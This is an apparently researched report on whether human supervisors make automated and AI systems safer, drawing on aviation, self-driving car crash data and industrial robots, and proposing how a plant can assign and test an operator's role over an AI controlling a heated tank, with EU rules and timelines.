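The 20% figure is weaker evidence than this suggests. It comes from a 2013 report by a working group from industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Trained observers collected data on 9,155 ordinary flights, and according to the report, malfunctions were "noted to be a threat" on 20% of them. Holbrook and colleagues describe these as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and the magazine article describes the crews' responses as keeping the flights safe. But a crew can manage a malfunction without preventing an accident, for example by noticing that a backup instrument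 has failed and flying on.

The number of accidents prevented depends on how many of the 48.8 million malfunctions would have caused one if the crew had done nothing:

| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident | Accidents prevented in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 |
| 1 in 157,000 | about 310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 49 |

Therefore, if at least one malfunction in 157,000 would otherwise have ended in an accident, crews prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. This seems likely because the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to reduce such risks, as the FAA's working group notes. But *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* reports that little or no quantitative data exists on how many accidents crews avert. It describes a joint NASA and FAA experiment that put pilots in a Boeing 737-800 simulator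 to measure their contribution to safety.

Today's airliners leave many failures to the crew because their designers expected a crew to be there. A pilotless aircraft would need automatic responses to the same failures. Even a good count of the failures that crews handle would mainly indicate how much those responses would have to handle, and would not show that an aircraft always needs a pilot.

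The working group's report supports both sides of the argument. Adverse weather was a threat on almost 60% of the observed flights, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned. Crews coped in the 20 major incidents the group reviewed, more than half of which involved malfunctions. Only 15% of the 26 accidents involved malfunctions. However, more than 60% of the accident reports identified a manual flying error. Pilots had been overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the accidents and out of the control loop in more than half. The group chose these accidents because they involved systems for managing the flight path, so the percentages don't apply to accidents in general.

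Some outcomes also have more than one cause, and a record of the outcome can't show how much each cause contributed. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines to a flock of birds in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, which investigators judged the most survivable option. The aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle helped too.

### Finding failures that didn't happen

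Holbrook and colleagues searched ordinary flight data for failures that had been prevented. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet, and used a program to find patterns that tended to precede the excess speed. They then looked for the same patterns in the other flights. In one of those flights, the pilot had slowed the descent in time and stayed within the limit.

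A plant could search its own log in the same way for batches that began like the burnt ones but ended well. The log would show what the operator did, but engineers would have to ask her why. Holbrook and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pilots. They also found that pilots and air traffic controllers seldom report such actions because they consider them part of the job.

This method can only find dangers that have caused trouble before, because the program learns the warning signs from flights that went wrong. It also can't prove that the pilot's action slowed the plane, since some flights with the same warning signs might have slowed down anyway.

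### The safety driver in Tempe

Self-driving cars are the physical AI with the most operating data, and companies have run them with and without a person at the wheel. The best-known failure of human supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

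An operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 17 metres in one second and 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds.

NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal Uber test vehicle crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* adds that the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving. The factory system might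 not have saved the pedestrian, but by switching it off, Uber removed a safeguard that didn't depend on the operator's attention and relied on her attention instead.

The finding matches the experiments on complacency, but a single crash can't show how often safety drivers fail. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Uber had 40 self-driving cars in Tempe. Most of the events were minor rear-end collisions. In one, the safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, and the car hit something else. That event counts as a crash with a safety driver on board, even though the driver may have prevented a much worse one.

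This count of 37 events does not give a rate. To determine whether onboard monitors make a robotaxi safer, researchers would need crashes per mile for the same software on the same roads, with and without a monitor. Simply comparing monitored cars with driverless ones could be misleading, because a company is likely to keep monitors in the cars it trusts least. Those cars might crash more often even if the monitors were preventing crashes.

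### Private cars that steer themselves

Many ordinary cars now have partial automation, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. The driver is therefore on the loop.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), an American research body, reports little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for several years, where partial automation brought no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

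With emergency braking, the person drives and the system acts only when a collision is close. With partial automation, the system does most of the driving and the person has to catch its mistakes. The result therefore suggests, but only tentatively, that it may be better for a machine to back up an active person than the reverse, because the study compared sets of car features and did not compare the two arrangements directly.

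A finding of no extra benefit could also result from two effects that cancel out. For example, partial automation might prevent ten crashes that the drivers would have caused, while inattentive supervision causes ten others. The total would stay the same, although both the automation and the supervision affected it. The finding isn't evidence that partial automation makes these cars more dangerous.

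The cars were between five and 11 years old, according to *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes*, and the researchers accept that newer systems may work better. Better data would help to settle this, but IIHS complains in *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do* that the US road-safety regulator doesn't require complete data on crashes involving automation.

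### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The largest set of figures on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
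|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The gap was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers.

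The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about three, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. If that estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance, which is a large improvement even at the low end. Three crashes are too few to say much about deaths separately.

Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

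The comparison group is all human drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. This is the right group for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars. It doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober professional in a new car, and Waymo says there are no public data for comparisons with taxis or unimpaired drivers.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it must report its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Its methods have also passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article by Waymo's researchers that covers the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* summarises the article's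 results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. The newer figures are similar after almost five times as many miles, so the early results were probably not due to luck.

This is strong evidence that an automated system can outperform average human drivers on these roads without anyone ready to take the wheel. It is much weaker evidence about whether supervision helps, because it compares Waymo's cars with people driving by themselves, not with the same cars with a safety driver. Driverless fleets also use remote staff, who can help when a car is stuck or its software can't determine what to do. Waymo's record includes the effect of this help, but the size of that effect can't be measured from the crash rates.

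### People within reach of the machine

A driverless car has one fewer person in it who could be injured, and a Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger may be empty. Some of the reduction in injury crashes may therefore come from having fewer people in the car rather than from better driving. Having fewer occupants can't explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

Exposure matters at least as much beside an industrial robot. Suppose a robot arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and somebody is within its reach 5% of the time. On average, the arm endangers a person once in 20,000 hours. The plant then assigns a supervisor, who stands within reach half the time to see the work properly. If the supervisor prevented nothing, the arm would endanger a person once in 2,000 hours, ten times as often. The supervisor has to prevent 90% of the dangerous movements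 to bring the risk back to its old level. A camera that let the supervisor watch from outside the fence would remove most of this extra exposure.

Technicians often have to reach into the machine for maintenance, set-up and clearing jams, sometimes with the guards open. To interpret injury records for these tasks, a plant needs to know how long people spend on them. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 robot injuries, 60 of them during these tasks. If the tasks take up only 5% of the hours that people spend near the robots, their injury rate per hour is nearly 30 times that of other work near the robots.

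Those 60 injuries are also weak evidence on whether somebody should approve the robot's actions. An operator who approves each movement from a control room may not protect a technician whose hands are in the machine when it restarts. A device that cuts the power when the guard opens does protect the technician, provided nobody has bypassed it. A better AI that causes fewer jams can also prevent injuries without any change in supervision, because technicians reach into the machine less often.

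### From roads and aircraft to factories

The engineering consultancy Exponent regards automated vehicles as a proving ground for AI in factories, ports and mines. It recommends validating a system only for specific conditions, as car makers do. For example, a mobile robot tested in mapped warehouse aisles isn't necessarily safe on a loading dock. The advice is sensible, but Exponent supports it with examples rather than accident data from factories.

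The methods for counting road accidents carry over well to factories and warehouses. Waymo's explanation of its method describes a mistake that a factory could easily repeat. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as the other two, but it looks twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with one crash in 200 miles. A warehouse would make the same error if it compared the crash rate of one AI-driven forklift with the number of collisions per hour across its whole fleet.

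The size of the human contribution is harder to transfer from one setting to another. Airline pilots train for malfunctions and usually work in pairs, and many failures have a checklist. The tank's operator may be alone with thirty other pieces of equipment and a fault that has no written procedure. But unlike the safety driver in Tempe, she may have minutes rather than a second to respond, and she may smell or hear the problem. Systems also differ in how safely they can stop. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and shutting down a chemical process can lead to a hazardous restart.

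Factories also have much less data to compare than Waymo, which runs similar cars in several cities and can compare them with millions of human drivers. A plant may have only one tank of its kind and no serious accidents in ten years, with or without an AI. Such a record is weak evidence of safety, as the start-ups before the Texas City explosion showed.

Safety improvements are hard to measure from accident statistics, even in aviation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the statistics. By then, thousands of other changes may have affected the accident rate.

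Suppose a chemical plant has a serious accident once in 100 years of operation on average, and removing human approval would double that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of operation with approval and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 similar plants in each group, the study would take about 23 years.

The AI systems at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres moved from human approval to direct control, but neither company's account compares accidents or injuries before and after the change. Such a comparison would probably include too few serious accidents to show whether the approval step had made anyone safer, because it would cover only one distillation tower or a few data centres.

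## Designing and testing the human role

A single plant will almost never have enough accidents to show whether its operators make an AI safer. But it can determine in advance which decisions suit a person, then stage faults to measure how well people handle them.

### Five questions about each decision

Plants should assign decisions one at a time, because the same operator may be an excellent judge of one and too slow for another. Five questions help:

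1. **How much time is there?** Compare the time before harm occurs with the slowest response the plant expects, since an average hides the late ones.
2. **Can someone undo a mistake?** Consider both acting wrongly and failing to act.
3. **What does the person know that the machine doesn't?** This includes anything she can hear, smell or learn from a colleague.
4. **What happens if nobody answers?** She may be busy, out of the room or unsure.
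5. **What else would prevent the harm?** Count only a safeguard that works independently and covers this particular hazard.

Too little time rules a person out, whatever the other answers are. If she has time but no extra information, her approval mostly adds delay. For the heated tank, the answers might be:

| | Slow setpoint change | Emergency shutdown | Unusual vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About ten minutes | Two minutes or less in a fast fault | Usually hours |
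| Reversible? | Yes, unless a thick batch burns onto the coil | A needless shutdown is, but a fire isn't | An inspection is, but a broken shaft isn't |
| What only the person knows | Sometimes the sound of the stirrer | Rarely anything that helps in time | Sound, feel and recent repairs |
| If nobody answers | The old setpoint stays | The steam stays on | The damage may grow |
| Independent safeguard | Interlock for overheating, none for burning | The interlock itself | A motor trip for extreme vibration |
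| Who decides | The AI in a narrow range, the operator outside it | The interlock | The operator and technician |

The plant could let the AI choose any setpoint from 78 to 84 °C by itself and require the operator's approval for the rest of its permitted range, 76 to 86 °C. If 2% of the 52,560 proposals a year fall outside the narrower range, the operator has about three a day to review, which is few enough to examine properly. She also needs a way to tell the AI what she hears. For example, a "thick batch" button could cap the setpoint at 83 °C until the batch is finished.

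The designers still have to decide what the system should do when the operator doesn't answer a proposal. Suppose one in 100 proposed setpoints above 84 °C would burn a batch, which costs $20,000, and holding back a sound one wastes $50 of product. Treating silence as approval costs an average of 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 per unanswered proposal. Treating it as refusal costs 0.99 × $50, or about $50, so the system should keep the old setpoint.

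In an emergency shutdown, the interlock closes the steam valve when the liquid reaches 95 °C, even if the operator is away. A fast fault can leave only two minutes before the liquid gets that hot. The shutdown depends on one reading, which the interlock measures with its own switch. Engineers make the human decision months in advance, when they choose the threshold and have time to argue about it.

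The operator should keep a stop button, because she may smell a leak that the interlock can't detect. She should be able to start a shutdown but not cancel or delay an automatic one. A person should also decide when to restart, since an automatic restart could turn the steam back on while a technician is working on the coil.

Letting a more capable AI control the shutdown would not solve the problem of time and independence and would add new ways to fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

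Suppose a sensor on the stirrer registers a vibration pattern that isn't in the records. The cause could be a thickening batch, a worn bearing or a bolt left loose during a recent repair. A thick batch needs heat and continued stirring, while a failing bearing may require someone to stop the stirrer, so engineers can't write one automatic response for both. To help identify the cause, the operator can listen to the stirrer and the technician can report what he recently repaired.

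False alarms are another reason to involve a person. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to compare an AI's false positives with how often real faults occur. If one vibration reading in 1,000 indicates a real fault, and the AI flags 90% of real faults and 1% of normal readings, 1,000 readings would produce an average of about ten false warnings and 0.9 true ones, so only about 8% of warnings would be real. Stopping the stirrer automatically after every warning would interrupt production about 12 times for each fault caught.

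The person's decision still needs limits. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the warning should go to the shift supervisor. The motor should stop automatically if vibration is extreme. The technician should start his inspection from outside the guards so that he isn't exposed to the fault while investigating it.

### Staging faults

Technicians test an interlock by simulating a temperature of 95 °C and checking that the valve closes. A plant can test the operator's part in a similar way:

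1. Choose faults that could really happen, such as a probe that reads three degrees low, a frozen reading, a sticking valve, or a proposal of 86 °C for a thick batch.
2. Present them at unpredictable times during ordinary work.
3. Mix in proposals that look strange but are sound.
4. Record what the operator does and when.
5. Afterwards, tell her about the test and ask what she noticed.

On the live tank, a small program could replace one of the AI's proposals on the operator's screen with a deliberately bad one. If she accepts it, the program keeps the current setpoint, records a miss and never sends the bad number to the controller. It should cancel the test if a real alarm sounds. These safeguards make live tests safe, but cancelling during alarms excludes the busiest moments, so the plant needs a simulator for those. A simulator with recorded sounds can also test faults that she would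 recognise by ear.

The tests should measure detection (the share of harmful proposals that the operator stops), response time and wrong overrides. Response time should run from the first clue until the tank is safe, including any walk to a valve. If the liquid would reach 95 °C in 24 minutes and she shuts off the steam in 26, that counts as a miss, even though she diagnosed the fault correctly.

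If a test measured only whether an operator catches bad proposals, one who rejects everything would score well. The test therefore also needs to count wrong overrides, in which the operator rejects or changes a sound proposal. Most of these waste a little steam, but some turn a safe action into a harmful one. Engineers can find out which by running both the operator's setpoint and the AI's on the simulator. The plant can then check whether the operator prevents more harm than she causes.

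Frequent tests can also give a misleadingly good result. If every tenth proposal is a staged fault, the operator will look much harder than she would on a normal night. If one real proposal in 1,000 is harmful, or about one a week, even one live test a week would double the number of bad proposals she sees. That is probably a reasonable compromise, and it may help keep her alert. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

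### How many trials support a claim of 90%

Ten staged faults are too few to support a plant's claim that its operator responds correctly and in time to at least 90% of faults. An operator whose true rate was only 80% would have a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of passing all ten.

A common standard is that somebody who doesn't exceed 90% should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. With no misses allowed, the number of trials n has to satisfy

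0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

The plant therefore needs 29 trials without a miss. If it allows some misses, it needs more trials:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

Even a good operator, one who responds correctly 95% of the time, has only a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of passing the 29-trial test, which allows no misses. Raising that chance to about 80% takes roughly 180 trials, with up to 11 misses allowed. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes 299 trials without a miss, which is one reason to be suspicious when a plant claims its operators are that reliable.

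These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the faults the plant will face. Repeating the low-reading probe trial 29 times would mostly show that the operator knows about that probe. Pooling a shift team's results can also hide one operator's poor performance, because four operators who catch every fault and one who misses half still average 90%.

Testing five operators 29 times each takes 145 trials, or almost three years at one a week on the live tank. A simulator can present four faults an hour and finish one operator's trials in a working day, but the operator knows she is being tested, so the result is closer to her best performance than to her usual one. The plant can run most trials on the simulator and use the live ones to check for a gap between simulator and live performance. If she catches 28 of 29 faults on the simulator but only six of ten on the tank,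 she knows what to do and the problem is probably attention or workload, which more training in diagnosis won't fix.

Measuring wrong overrides takes more trials because they are rarer. To support a claim that the operator turns fewer than one in 500 sound proposals into harmful ones, the plant needs about 1,500 sound proposals with no harmful change. Ordinary operation supplies that many in under 11 days, and the engineers only have to examine the ones she changed.

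### Running the tank without the AI

Operators' manual skills fade if they only watch the AI, so they also have to practice running the tank with it switched off. The drill needs a measurable target, such as bringing the liquid within one degree of the operator's setpoint in 30 minutes and keeping it there for an hour.

If each of the five operators runs the tank by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, she makes 48 setpoint decisions per shift, or 576 a year. That is about 5% of the 10,500 a year she made before the plant installed the AI, but far more than she would make if she took over only during occasional failures. These shifts take 40 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, so the plant gives up about 5% of the AI's savings.

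Drills should start on the simulator, then move to the real tank during quiet shifts. Later drills should also remove the AI's forecasts and alarm summaries, because a failure could disable those too. An operator who can choose setpoints by hand may still struggle if she has relied on an AI forecast to know when cold feed will arrive.

Written triggers make it easier to switch the AI off in time. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate. At the tank, triggers could include a frozen sensor, setpoints that swing back and forth, or a conflict between the AI's proposal and what the operator can hear. The operator needs permission to act on these triggers without calling anyone. At Yokkaichi, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Drills are a good way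 to find out whether operators feel they need to ask.

After a failure, the AI should return to service in stages. It can propose actions for a few shifts while the operator runs the tank, and the engineers can compare its proposals with the operator's actions before they give it control again.

### After a model update

Test results may no longer apply after the AI is updated, because an update can remove the mistakes that operators have learned to spot and introduce others that look more plausible. A new screen, sensor or operating limit can also make earlier results out of date. The plant should record the software version with each result and repeat the tests after any change that could affect what operators see or do.

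If the vendor updates the model every month, 29 new trials per operator is about one a day. Few plants will do this. They can instead ask for fewer updates, repeat only the trials that the update could affect, or stop claiming 90% and rely more on automatic protection. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that let the plant decide when to enable or disable AI features and require the vendor to disclose signs of improper advice or actions. They also recommend testing AI away from the live process first, eventually with real control hardware connected.

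### What the rules require, and when

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight, but they don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
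- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Most of this fits the tank well. A safe stop, for example, would hand the tank back to the ordinary controller with a suitable setpoint, because freezing the AI's last choice could leave a thick batch at 86 °C. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or response time and doesn't mention staged faults. Awareness of over-reliance is also a low standard, because an operator who knows about it can still miss a bad setpoint.

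*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

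The tank's AI may not be high-risk. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. According to its explanatory text, a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function. The tank's AI could still meet the second part of the definition if a bad setpoint could injure someone, though an independent interlock would presumably help the plant argue that it couldn't. Even if the AI is a safety component, it would count as high-risk only if it also belonged to a listed use or to a type of product that the Act covers.

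The 2026 amendment removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to a timetable from AREA (2026), a trade association for refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) interprets the change as affecting how authorities will assess AI-enabled machinery, without immediately creating new obligations for all machinery.

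Manufacturers still have duties before 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, although no harmonised standards for AI exist under it yet. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need third-party assessment.

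For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, the Machinery Regulation divides the work between person and machine much as the tank's shutdown does. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's commands. Depending on the risk, it must also work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both. It must not run when the supervisory function is inactive.

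ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its 2025 edition has one part for robot makers and another for the companies that build robots into workplaces, and it incorporates earlier guidance, published separately, on people and robots sharing a space. One of its safeguards is a three-position switch for people who work near a moving robot in manual mode. The robot moves only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, and stops if she lets go or squeezes hard. A startled person might do either, so the design doesn't depend on her making the right choice.

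The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is also voluntary. The agencies advise plants to limit AI control without a human in the loop, and to record the AI's decisions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish its actions from an operator's. They also advise plants to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. They note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications industrial systems need.

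| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary, published 3 December 2025 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in products it still covers directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

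### Control, blame and consent

A plant could meet a general duty of oversight with an operator who can't control the AI. Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight rules for government algorithms commonly have this result. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise his argument, such rules generally leave an algorithm's basic flaws in place. They also make the algorithm look legitimate and protect vendors and agencies from accountability. For example, a plant whose vendor knows that the AI overheats thick batches could add an approval step, pass its audit and never fix the fault. Chiodo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that human involvement increases the uptake of AI while possibly reducing its accuracy, which would make Green's concern more serious.

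Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The tank's log would record that the operator approved 86 °C, even if her screen showed no sign of a problem and she had 30 other machines to watch. The managers who chose the AI, the screen and her workload wouldn't appear in it.

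Defenders of human authority usually reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. One is accountability. If a learned system causes harm that nobody intended or could foresee, it may be unclear who is responsible, and giving named people authority over the system is one way to make that clear. Another is consent. In medicine, Salloch and Eriksen, whom Chiodo and colleagues cite, argue that patients as well as doctors should take part in deciding whether and how to use an AI. The equivalent at the plant is a technician who can refuse to work beside a robot until someone stops it. He should have that power even if using it doesn't lower the accident rate, because he is the one who could be seriously injured.

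This is a good argument for giving people authority, but it isn't evidence that they prevent accidents. Plant managers who keep an approval step for accountability shouldn't also count it as protection unless they have tested it. The argument also depends on people having real authority. An operator with 50 seconds and a misleading screen can't give meaningful consent, and it is hard to see why she should be held responsible for the result.

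Staged faults help with both objections. If operators catch only 30% of bad setpoints in a test, managers can no longer claim that human approval makes a known flaw acceptable. After an accident, the same result is evidence that the role was too hard for almost anyone, which makes it harder to blame one operator. Managers therefore have a reason to avoid the tests, and operators have a reason to resist them if a miss could get them fired. The plant can reduce operators' resistance by using the results to change the role rather than to discipline people.

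Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person and an AI repeatedly adjust each other's work, it becomes harder to trace the outcome to either of them. More human involvement therefore doesn't always make responsibility clearer. The plant can settle some of this before an accident by writing down who is responsible for what. Engineers could be responsible for the AI's limits, managers for staffing and acting on test results, and operators for the decisions they had the time, information and power to make.
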